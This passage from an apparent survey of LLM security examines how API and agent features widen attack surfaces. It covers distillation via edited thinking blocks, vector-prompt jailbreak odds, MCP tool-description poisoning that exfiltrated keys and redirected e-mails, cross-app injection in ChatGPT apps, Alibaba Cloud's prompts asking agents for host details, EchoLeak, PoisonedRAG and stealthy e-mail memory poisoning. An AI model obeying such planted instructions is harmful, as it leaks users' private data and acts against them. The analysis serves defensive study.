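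Removing prefill reduced the number of possible attacks on Claude. It is harder to judge how much it reduced the success rate of attacks, because the release notes and the migration guide give no test results with and without the feature. People who run open models on their own computers can still write the start of any reply, so the change does nothing to prevent misuse of those models.

### Encrypted reasoning and the check on history

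Even without prefill, a caller can edit the earlier conversation. This has ordinary uses, such as adding sample exchanges to show the model what a good reply looks like, or replacing a long stretch of conversation with a summary, which is known as compaction. An agent that works for hours needs some form of compaction because its context is limited and every token costs money.

In 2026, Anthropic restricted this editing for conversations that include the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the change, which concerns "thinking blocks", records of the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers. The API returns these blocks encrypted, so the developer's program can't read them, but it sends them back with the next request to let Claude continue from that reasoning.

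Anthropic says a user could obtain the hidden reasoning in readable form by altering the messages before a thinking block. It calls this a common technique in distillation campaigns, which may use thousands of fake accounts. The reasoning is particularly valuable to distillers. Anthropic publicly argues for stopping such campaigns because the resulting models can gain dangerous abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It also has a commercial interest in not training its competitors' models.

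The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. The request then goes through, but Claude answers without that earlier reasoning.

Anthropic introduced the check gradually. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse in new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. This gave older customers some time to adapt, but the check was incomplete in the meantime.

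The check probably disrupts compaction the most. When a developer's program replaces old messages with a summary, it changes the context before the later thinking blocks, and the check can't distinguish an honest summary from an attempt to extract the reasoning. Programs that insert reminders into earlier messages or change the available tools partway through a task have the same problem. Removing the thinking blocks keeps these programs running, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces, and advises against it as a long-term setting.

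Anthropic now offers its own ways to do these jobs. Developers can add instructions or tools later in the conversation without changing the earlier text. Anthropic says that, for Opus 5.5, its servers can also write the summary and, under certain conditions, keep the thinking blocks in the remaining messages valid. Developers who used to write their own summaries give up some control, but they may save money because the API can reuse work from earlier requests when the text is unchanged.

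Callers of the newest Claude models can still carry encrypted reasoning from one request to the next and edit the conversation, but they can't keep a reasoning block after editing the text before it. OpenAI imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt. Each feature was acceptable alone, and the exposure came from using them together.

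Under a related rule, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Thinking blocks may contain private information that isn't visible in a transcript, so without this rule someone who shared a transcript could expose more than they realised. The rule also makes it harder for distillers to continue under new accounts after Anthropic bans their old ones.

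Preserved thinking is designed to protect the reasoning, not to stop jailbreaks, and a developer who lets the API remove the blocks can still rewrite earlier messages. Anthropic's explanation doesn't include figures on distillation before and after the change, so the drawbacks for developers are easier to see than the benefits. However, a company fighting fake accounts has good reason not to publish everything it knows.

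### Vector prompts

All the features above let a caller supply text. Yang and colleagues at Salesforce want providers to accept numbers as well, which they argue would make models easier to customise without fundamentally increasing the risk of leakage. No major provider's experience is available to test the idea, so it can only be judged on their argument.

A model begins by converting every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. With a text prompt, the caller can only use vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary. With a vector prompt, the caller chooses the numbers directly. If $E$ is the set of token vectors, each with $d$ numbers, then a text prompt of $n$ tokens is a point in $E^n$, and a vector prompt of the same length can be any point in $\mathbb{R}^{nd}$. Since

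$$E^n \subset \mathbb{R}^{nd},$$

every text prompt has a vector equivalent, but almost no vector prompt has a text equivalent. In one demonstration, the researchers put 32 vectors in front of the input to Llama 3 8B. Each has 4,096 numbers, so that is 131,072 numbers to adjust.

This extra freedom is useful. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on sorting film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. As the number of examples grew, automatically improved text prompts soon stopped getting better, while vector prompts continued to improve. The researchers found the vectors using gradients, which are calculated inside the model and show how to adjust each number. Customers of a hosted model can't access gradients, so they would have to search by trial and error, which generally works less well.

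For the security argument, they assume an attacker who can send requests and see the outputs but has no access to the weights, gradients or internal state. They also assume that the provider limits the number of requests and monitors them. Under these conditions, everything the attacker learns has to come through the outputs, and vector prompts don't change what the outputs can contain. If the attacker makes $N$ requests and each reply has $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, the replies can carry at most

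$$N\,T \log_2 V$$

bits of information, whatever form the prompts take.

The size of the replies does limit how much information an attacker can extract, but the limit is not very reassuring. With 1,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000, it is about 15 million bits. Text prompts and vector prompts share this limit, but one might still let an attacker extract far more of what they want than the other. Logit bias, a setting on the request, doesn't add any new kind of information to the reply, yet Carlini's team needed it to recover the width of commercial models. This doesn't show that vector prompts would leak the width too, because logit bias acts at a different point in the computation. But it does show that two interfaces aren't necessarily equally risky just because their outputs look the same.

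Yang and colleagues partly accept this. They acknowledge that vector prompts may make searching for particular behaviours more efficient, and that they have no formal proof that the risks are equal. They still call the two interfaces "risk-equivalent" under comparable access. Their argument supports the weaker conclusion that vector prompts don't give the attacker a new kind of output to observe.

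The argument works much less well for jailbreaks, which the paper doesn't analyse. A jailbreaker wants a harmful reply, which is already possible with text, so what matters is how many attempts it takes. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts with text and once in 10 with vectors, and the provider cuts the attacker off after 100. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one success is

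$$1 - 0.9999^{100} \approx 1\%$$

with text and

$$1 - 0.9^{100} \approx 99.997\%$$

with vectors. The possible outputs are the same in both cases. By the same reasoning, hosted fine-tuning would be harmless as well, because a fine-tuned model also replies in ordinary tokens.

The paper's two main claims are also in some tension. It recommends vector prompts because they control the model more effectively than text does, but then they might also work better than text at steering a model away from refusing. A film-review test can't show whether they do, and an attacker without gradients might find the search too slow to be practical. The sensible next step would be to give testers the proposed interface and compare how many attempts they need to get past refusals with text and with vectors.

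Monitoring would also be harder. A provider can read a suspicious text prompt, or have another model read it, but a person can't interpret 131,072 numbers. Output filters and limits on the number of requests would still work.

A provider could reduce the risk by controlling who supplies the vectors. Yang and colleagues have in mind application developers, whose users could still send only text. The provider could also calculate the vectors itself from a developer's examples, which would stop attackers from searching through the numbers directly. But it would then have to screen the examples, and would face the same difficulties that Davies and colleagues found in screening fine-tuning data.

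## Tools, connected apps and how features combine

The features discussed so far change what a model reads, what it has learned or how it replies. A tool lets it act outside the conversation, for example by running a search, making a booking or sending an e-mail. Tools also bring in text written by strangers, often into the same context as the user's private data. The danger of a new tool therefore depends heavily on what the model can already access.

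### What happens in a tool call

As an example, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, describe someone who has connected a flight-booking app and a calendar app to ChatGPT and asks for a flight to Tokyo next Friday. The request goes through roughly these steps:

1. ChatGPT's software places a description of each available tool in the model's context. The developer of each app wrote its descriptions.
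2. The model judges that the flight app's search tool fits the request and writes a call, which names the tool and gives the destination and date.
3. The software sends the call to the app's server, which runs the search. The model only writes text and runs nothing itself.
4. The server returns the flights, and the software adds them to the context. The model then answers the user or makes another call, for instance to put the departure in the calendar.

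Outsiders' text can enter at step 1, because whoever built the tool writes its description, and at step 4, because the result can contain anything. A tool that reads e-mail, for example, returns whatever people have sent. Some platforms also let an app post messages into the conversation after its tool has run.

Information leaves at step 3, because the details in the call go to the app's server. A single outside tool can therefore bring text in and carry data out.

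A dishonest flight app that can't open the user's calendar might try to get a model with calendar access to do it. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks authority tricks it into misusing the authority it has. Ordinary access checks often miss this because the calendar app receives a properly authorised call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it should take there.

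### Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

In its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), the security company Invariant Labs disclosed a weakness in how tools connect to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model reads the full description of every connected tool, but users typically see a shortened version, so a malicious developer can put instructions in the part that users don't see.

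Invariant Labs tested this on Cursor, a coding agent, using a tool that appeared only to add numbers. The agent read a configuration file and the user's private login keys, then sent them to the tool's server as part of the call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the keys.

In a second test, the researchers connected the adding tool alongside a trusted e-mail tool. The adding tool's description changed how the agent used the e-mail tool, so the agent sent all the user's e-mails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent didn't need to call the malicious tool, because having its description in the context was enough.

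A server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved them. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full text, using software to detect later changes, and controlling how data moves between servers. It sells products for controlling that data flow, but the demonstrations don't depend on them. In its disclosure, Invariant Labs named Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among the companies with susceptible products and reported no fix from any of them. Thirteen months later, Wang and colleagues found that a tool's description could still influence GPT-5.5 Thinking in ChatGPT.

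### Custom GPTs and text that arrives by another route

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that developers set up with their own instructions, files and tools. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) tried to get popular custom GPTs to use their built-in tools in ways that broke OpenAI's rules. The three forbidden tasks were drawing a violent picture, listing system files and summarising an erotic story. The researchers made the same requests in three ways and counted a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

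| Where the request was | Success rate |
|---|---|
| In the chat | 40.5% |
| In another program that ChatGPT could read | 92.2% |
| In an uploaded file | 95.4% |

The difference looks enormous because the chat figure covers only plain requests, which worked in 62 of 153 cases. When the researchers reworded the other 91 requests, their best method worked in 69. An attacker who tried the plain request and then that method would therefore have succeeded in 131 cases, or about 86%. The connected program mostly saved the attacker from having to find a good rewording.

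The researchers also told the GPTs to follow the instructions in the program or file. An attacker can't count on a victim to do that, so the experiment is closer to a jailbreak than to an attack on an unsuspecting user. It suggests that ChatGPT's defences were weaker against commands from a tool or file than against the same commands typed by the user.

Wu and colleagues don't report any fix by OpenAI. They propose that developers add instructions for the GPT to check the purpose of every tool call and never obey commands found in files or outside content. On reconstructed copies of some of the GPTs, these instructions reduced the attacks' success rates by 83 percentage points on average, to between 0% and 19%. The test reused the earlier attacks, so new attacks designed to get around the instructions might succeed more often.

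### ChatGPT apps

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to a newer kind of outside app in October 2025, and the catalogue grew from 122 apps that December to 888 by early May 2026. The apps a user connects share one context, so the model can combine their results, but text from one app can also affect how the model uses another.

Wang and colleagues built a malicious app for finding tourist attractions and an honest one for finding hotels, and used both only in their own accounts. The malicious app worked through an official interface that lets apps post follow-up messages to the model. When the user later asked for hotels, the model searched in Osaka instead of Tokyo. In another version, the model called the hotel app although the user had not asked for a hotel.

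Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, although one model needed different wording. The study marks each model as vulnerable without giving a success rate, so readers can't tell whether a model failed every time or only occasionally.

The researchers then tested other routes on GPT-5.5 Thinking:

| Route for the app's text | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow-up message | Influenced the model |
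| Tool description | Influenced the model |
| Suggested quotation in the user's message box | Influenced the model once the user pressed "send" |
| Structured data in a tool's result | Reached the model, which resisted every version tried |
| Plain text in the result of an app's on-screen panel | ChatGPT removed it before the model read it |
| Saved state of an app's panel | Never reached the model |

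An app can return a result as plain text or as structured data, and attacks using each format failed for different reasons. ChatGPT's software deleted the plain text, which should stop an attack however persuasive its wording. The structured data reached the model, and only the model's behaviour prevented harm, so a better-worded attack might still succeed.

The follow-up interface also accepted two undocumented settings. One gave the app's message the same priority as a system prompt, and the other hid the message from the user. Wang and colleagues didn't need either setting for the basic attack, and they found no outside app using them in the code they could analyse. They suspect OpenAI added the settings for its own apps. Removing them apparently wouldn't affect other developers, since the official documentation doesn't mention them.

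They reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. The interface and the settings were still available in May.

Removing the whole interface would be harder for OpenAI because seventy-five apps used it, often for good reasons. One language-learning app, for example, asks the model to write a practice sentence after each vocabulary quiz. Removing the interface would also leave tool descriptions as a route for attacks. The researchers would prefer to give each app a separate context and check whatever passes between apps. But the checker would have to be a language model reading ordinary text, and a malicious app could try to mislead it too.

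An attacker would have to get an app through OpenAI's review, which the researchers didn't attempt. They argue that review offers limited protection because an approved app can fetch the text of its messages from its own server.

### Claude for Chrome and Alibaba Cloud

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams disclosed weaknesses in AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, from the firm Manifold Security, found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Any other extension in the user's browser could fake the click that starts one of Claude's built-in tasks and so make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high, and critical for users who had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking.

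The flaw was that the ordinary code around the language model didn't check whether the click was real, so an attacker didn't have to trick the model. The obvious repair would be to add that check. Training the model to resist malicious text wouldn't stop a fake click. The flaw became more serious when combined with a second feature that let Claude act silently.

The Alibaba Cloud case from December 2026 is odder because the service itself supplied the instructions. Alibaba Cloud offers a command-line program that people and their AI agents use to manage rented computers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) traces the story to a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX. Some of the developer's routine queries had come back with a long message addressed to the AI agent. It asked for the computer's login name and internet address, the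 location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and permitted tools, none of which the queries required.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed in a statement on Weibo that it had sent such prompts, calling them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts and to use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use. The developer had sent nothing back, and The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had sent anything back. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data.

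The trigger for the message remains unclear. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could produce the message with a single request, and another forum user couldn't reproduce it. The developer checked that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain, which makes it unlikely that an intruder was rewriting the replies, though a message from a verified sender can still be unsafe for an agent to follow.

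### The lethal trifecta

Many of these cases share a structure that Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had already described. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content, and an agent with all three may follow them and send the attacker the private data.

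The first test by Invariant Labs fits this description. The login keys were the private data, the tool's description was the untrusted content, and the call to the tool's server carried the keys out. A single connector can supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public reports that anyone could file, read private code, and post proposed changes publicly.

Willison listed similar leaks in products from most of the large providers:

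| Provider | Affected products |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and its plugins (2023), Operator (2025) |
| Google | Bard (2023), NotebookLM and AI Studio (2024) |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Copilot and GitHub Copilot Chat (2024), Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's MCP server (2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude's iOS app (2024) |
| xAI | Grok (2024) |
| Amazon | Amazon Q (2024) |

Later in 2025, researchers at PromptArmor demonstrated another leak in Google's Antigravity, a coding tool. According to Willison's summary in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a poisoned web guide could make Gemini collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

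According to Willison, the vendors fixed almost all the problems on the June list promptly, usually by closing the route that carried the data out. They didn't have to make the model immune to malicious text, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But a vendor can only close routes in its own product. Users who connect tools from several companies may recreate the combination themselves, and the route out is easy to overlook. For example, a request to load an image from a website can carry stolen data.

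### Counting leak paths

The trifecta also explains why the same feature can be dangerous in one system and harmless in another. Suppose an agent has $r$ private sources, $u$ untrusted sources and $w$ outward channels. A leak path consists of one of each: an untrusted source supplies the instructions, a private source supplies the data, and an outward channel carries it away. If everything can reach everything else through the model's context, the number of leak paths is

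$$L = r \times u \times w.$$

An agent might be able to read three data stores (a customer database, a calendar and a file store), read two kinds of outside content (web pages and public reviews), and send data out in two ways (e-mails and web forms). It would then have $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ leak paths. The table shows the effect of adding one more feature.

| Added feature | Leak paths | Increase |
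|---|---|---|
| A calculator that runs on the developer's own computer | $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ | 0 |
| Another private source | $4 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$ | 4 |
| Another untrusted source | $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ | 6 |
| Another outward channel | $3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$ | 6 |
| A connector that is all three | $4 \times 3 \times 3 = 36$ | 24 |

(The example is simplified. A tool that opens web pages can also carry data out, so a real analyst should count every role a tool plays.)

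Without the web pages and the reviews, the agent has $3 \times 0 \times 2 = 0$ leak paths, and adding a third outward channel still leaves it with $3 \times 0 \times 3 = 0$. In general, a new outward channel adds $r \times u$ paths, where $r$ is the number of private data sources and $u$ is the number of untrusted sources, so it adds none if the agent has no private data or reads nothing untrusted.

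So a new affordance doesn't always enlarge the attack surface for leaks. Adding a feature never reduces the number of leak paths if the rest of the system stays the same, but many features leave it unchanged. Manadhata and Wing's theorem gives a stronger result because they count every new interaction as a "potential attack", so even the calculator adds some.

The number of paths each feature appears to add also depends on the order of launch. Suppose a company starts with only the three private sources. When it adds the two untrusted sources, the count stays at zero, and when it then adds the two outward channels, the count jumps to 12. A security team that reviewed each launch separately would blame the outward channels. If the company had added the outward channels first, the team would have blamed the untrusted sources, although the finished system would be identical. The 12 paths come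 from the combination, so there is no single answer to how many of them one feature caused.

The risk of a leak doesn't rise in simple proportion to the number of leak paths, because the paths all run through the same model. If each path instead had an independent 1% chance of working, going from 12 paths to 18 would raise the chance of at least one success from 11.4% to 16.5%. If a malicious web page can take control of the agent, the attacker probably needs only one way out, so the first outward channel usually adds much more risk than the third, which may add very little. If the model resists the page, extra channels don't help that attack at all.

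Developers can also reduce the count without removing any features, by splitting the work. Let one session use the three private sources and the two outward channels, and another use the two untrusted sources and the same two channels. The total is now

$$(3 \times 0 \times 2) + (0 \times 2 \times 2) = 0.$$

The company still has all seven features, but no session has all three ingredients. The company can no longer do tasks that need private data and web pages together. The separation also fails if text from one session gets into the other, for example through a shared memory.

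### Meta's Rule of Two

A similar idea appears in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published in October of that year. An agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

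The name comes partly from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline from the project behind the Chrome browser. Under this rule, programmers should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browsers must constantly read untrustworthy pages, so Chromium's developers have long had to accept hostile input and limit what it can do.

Meta gives an invented example for each permitted pair:

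| Agent | Property it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with access to a company's live systems | Untrustworthy inputs | The developer filters everything it reads by author |
| Web research assistant | Sensitive access | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logged-in accounts |
| Travel assistant with the user's personal details | Free action and communication | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only links from trusted sources |

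An agent can also switch to a different pair of capabilities partway through a session. It might start by browsing the web with no access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access. By then it may have read malicious instructions, but it has no way to send anything to the attacker.

Under this rule, whether a feature is acceptable depends on the session it's added to, which a list of approved and forbidden features couldn't express. For example, web browsing is fine for the research assistant but a serious problem for the coding agent.

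### Harm without a leak

The trifecta covers only data theft. In the ChatGPT apps experiment, the hotel search went to the wrong city without any private information leaving the conversation. A more powerful tool could have booked the room. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged this limit of his idea and praised Meta for including the ability to change things.

A fuller count would include these attacks. If $s$ is the number of tools that can change something, there are another $u \times s$ routes from an untrusted source to a harmful action. Both of the example agent's outward channels can change things, because sending an e-mail or submitting a form has effects of its own. The agent therefore has $2 \times 2 = 4$ of these routes. Removing all its private data would eliminate the leak paths but leave these four, so an attacker could still make it send abusive e-mails.

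Willison soon raised the same objection to Meta's rule. The original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change things. He pointed out that this pair can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any system that matters for the user's security. An agent without such access can write and communicate freely only where mistakes have no critical consequences, as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

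Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more accurate but harder to apply, because developers have to decide which systems matter, and for whom, as well as whether an agent has private data. Meta's research assistant can fill in forms on any website, so an attacker might use it to bother strangers even if its own user is safe. Meta says the rule doesn't cover spam, mistakes by the agent or false information in its replies, and recommends using it alongside other precautions.

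Deciding whom to trust is also difficult. Meta suggests, as one option, letting an e-mail agent read only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. An attacker who breaks into a friend's account would get past this. Before December 2026, most Alibaba Cloud customers would presumably have counted the company's own replies as trusted. An agent with three private sources, two outward channels and no other outside text would then have seemed to have no leak paths. Counting Alibaba's replies as untrusted gives it $3 \times 1 \times 2 = 6$ leak paths, although nobody has added a feature.

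The biggest practical problem is that people often want all three properties together. An e-mail assistant is most useful if it can read messages from anyone, search old correspondence and send replies. Meta mainly proposes human approval, but admits that users may confirm a warning without reading it and that approval works poorly for some background tasks. For an assistant like this, the rule mainly shows where the developer needs another safeguard, and the system's safety then depends on how well that safeguard works.

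## Retrieval and memory

An e-mail assistant uses retrieval when it searches old messages and memory when it saves its owner's preferences. Both features put stored text into the model's context, and either can combine private data with untrusted content, two parts of the trifecta, even if the user hasn't connected any outside apps.

Retrieval usually takes three steps:

1. Index: software cuts each document into passages and converts every passage into a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
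2. Search: the software converts the user's request into a vector and looks for the passages closest to it.
3. Insert: the software copies the best few passages into the model's context, and the model uses them to answer.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If $q$ is the request's vector and $d$ is a passage's vector, it is

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an employee's question about refunds has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The company's refund policy, at (1, 0), scores 0.80. A stranger's e-mail about refunds, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96, and the canteen menu, at (0, 1), scores 0.60. The stranger's e-mail ranks first because the formula measures only similarity, not who wrote the passage.

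Memory also takes three steps. The system writes something down, keeps it, and reinserts it into the context of later sessions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents with no memory, agents whose memory lasts for one session, and agents whose memory persists across sessions. OpenClaw keeps its persistent memory in ordinary text files and loads some of them for every task. Other agents store memories in a database and fetch only the relevant ones, so their memory works much like retrieval.

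A hostile document affects only the requests that fetch it, whereas a hostile memory can affect every later session. Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw a similar distinction in their table of attacks between a malicious prompt, which normally lasts for a session, and a poisoned document or memory, which stays in the index or memory store.

A poisoned memory isn't always worse than a poisoned document. Suppose each of a company's 500 employees makes 1,000 requests a year, and 2% of those requests fetch a poisoned document from a shared collection. The document enters the context 20 times per employee, or 10,000 times in all. A poisoned memory that one employee's assistant always loads enters the context 1,000 times, so it has far more influence over that employee but doesn't reach the others.

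### EchoLeak and a similar flaw at Salesforce

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work that retrieves material from the user's e-mail, files and other connected services. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending the victim a single e-mail. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to click anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account.

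Retrieval could put a stranger's e-mail in the same context as the victim's private material, and instructions in the e-mail could then make Copilot send that material out. Anything in Copilot's context was at risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past Microsoft's existing classifier for injected instructions and its system for removing suspicious links from replies.

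Copilot also follows the company's permission rules, which control what each user may read. These rules couldn't stop EchoLeak, because Copilot was a confused deputy that used the victim's own access to retrieve data for the attacker. They should still have limited the loss to documents the victim was allowed to open.

In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the people who found the exploit argue that an "underprivileged" e-mail shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data. Enforcing that is harder than checking who may open a file, because the software would have to track which parts of the context came from strangers and limit how much those parts influence the reply, even though the model reads everything together.

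Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, and the finders published their report on 11 June. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. TechRepublic reported that Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the problem on its side and customers didn't have to do anything. According to Microsoft's disclosure, as summarised in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. EchoLeak therefore seems to have led to no theft, though a criminal who found it first could have stolen a great deal.

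Aim Labs warned that any application built on a language model might have a similar weakness if it accepts untrusted input. It also said that existing public guardrails didn't address the problem. Aim Labs sells a guardrail that it says does, but a case at Salesforce supports the general warning.

In September 2025, the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for working with customer records. A stranger could put instructions in a public enquiry form, and Salesforce would store the enquiry with a company's sales records. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent could follow the instructions and send customer data to an outside address. Salesforce had a list of permitted addresses, but it included a web domain whose registration had expired. Salesforce took back control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for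 the agent's output.

Strangers could already write text into the database through the sales enquiry form, but before Agentforce only people and ordinary software read it. Once an agent read it too, strangers could use the form to give the agent instructions.

### Poisoned document collections

An attacker may want to make a system give a false answer rather than steal data. Zou, Geng and colleagues tested this in PoisonedRAG, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They chose questions in advance and, for each one, added five malicious passages to a collection of millions. The systems gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time.

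The model reads only the passages that the software inserts, not the whole collection. If the software inserts five passages and five malicious ones match the question best, the model may see no honest passage, even if the malicious ones make up only 0.00025% of a collection of two million. A larger collection helps only if it contains honest passages that match the question better.

The 90% figure applies to questions the attackers picked, so it doesn't mean five passages could corrupt answers on every subject. The attackers also had to get their passages into the collection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that this is easy with an open wiki or forum but may require an insider if the collection is closed. A company can therefore keep retrieval and make poisoning much harder by controlling who can add documents. It can't do this as easily with an inbox, which has to accept messages from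 strangers to be useful.

### Keeping private records out of the weights

Retrieval can also protect people if a developer uses it instead of training a model on their private records. Some customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is closing, may do this.

Models can memorise parts of their training data. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), attackers may be able to extract this text, especially if it was rare, duplicated or over-represented. A hospital that fine-tunes one model on all its patients' records gives every user access to the same weights. It can't separate out the weights for one patient and restrict them to that patient's doctor.

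With retrieval, the hospital's software can check a doctor's access rights before it gives the model any record. The model never receives records the doctor isn't allowed to see, so the doctor can't extract them with a prompt. Deletion is also simpler, because once the hospital removes a patient's record from the index, later searches won't find it. Removing the record's influence from a fine-tuned model may require training the model again without it.

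Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records and each doctor may see 50 of them. (These numbers are invented.) An attacker who takes over one doctor's account can get at most 50 records through retrieval. If the hospital had fine-tuned a model on all 10,000, the attacker might extract some share $m$ of them. Retrieval exposes fewer records if

$$10{,}000\,m > 50,$$

which means that $m$ is greater than 0.5%. If the model has memorised almost nothing, fine-tuning could come out ahead on this measure. (Retrieval also gives the attacker complete and current records, while text extracted from a model may be partial or garbled.)

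If the hospital forgets the access check, an attacker with any account could reach all 10,000 records, and retrieval would be at least as bad as fine-tuning for every value of $m$. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this mistake to an old kind of website flaw, in which a visitor can open somebody else's record by asking for it directly because the site doesn't check who is asking.

In *The Good and the Bad* (2024), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues got systems with retrieval to repeat passages from private collections, but they also found that connecting a collection made a model less likely to reveal text it had memorised during training. The leaks show what can happen when anyone who can query a system can reach everything in it. The second result is encouraging, but the memorised text came from the model's original training, so the study didn't directly compare fine-tuning with retrieval on the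 same records.

Even a good access check covers only the data that passes through it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that leaks from weights, retrieval stores, logs and memories need different defences. An access rule on documents won't protect a password that a developer wrote into the system prompt. The vectors in an index may reveal something about the documents. If an assistant has copied part of a patient's record into its memory, deleting the original doesn't delete the copy.

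### False memories

In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content, such as a web page, could plant a false memory in ChatGPT. In the Mac app, that memory could make ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI updated the app to block this transfer, but Rehberger warned that untrusted content could still write memories.

A false memory can do harm without an outward channel, for instance by changing the assistant's advice. *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how companies have tried to exploit this for advertising. Some websites have buttons that open the visitor's AI assistant and ask it to summarise the page. The links behind some of these buttons also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

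In 60 days of checking links that had appeared in e-mails, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some of the tools for making the buttons were freely available. Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's memory, but says the results varied between assistants and over time.

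This route combines memory with another affordance, a link that fills in the user's message. The assistant receives the company's words as if the user had typed them, so a rule that gives outside documents no authority may not apply.

Microsoft says that Copilot now filters known injection patterns, separates user instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

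Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning as an attack by someone with access to the agent's internals, a category they consider severe but less practical. Two studies from July 2026 suggest that this underestimates what outsiders can do. In one of them, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only send the victim an e-mail and never sees how the agent responds.

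The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. They used a working mail server, fictional users and isolated computers. They trained a model to write the malicious e-mails, then tested it on 56 new cases involving risks such as bad medical advice and financial loss.

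The trained attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule. It succeeded in 71.4% against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either agent, so a developer who tried only those would have thought both were safe. The trained attack also worked on two other agents, and on two agents that kept their memories in a database instead of text files.

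Existing defences gave uneven protection. One detector missed about 92% of the malicious e-mails. Another, which reviewed the agent's actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw but only 40% of those on the Claude agent.

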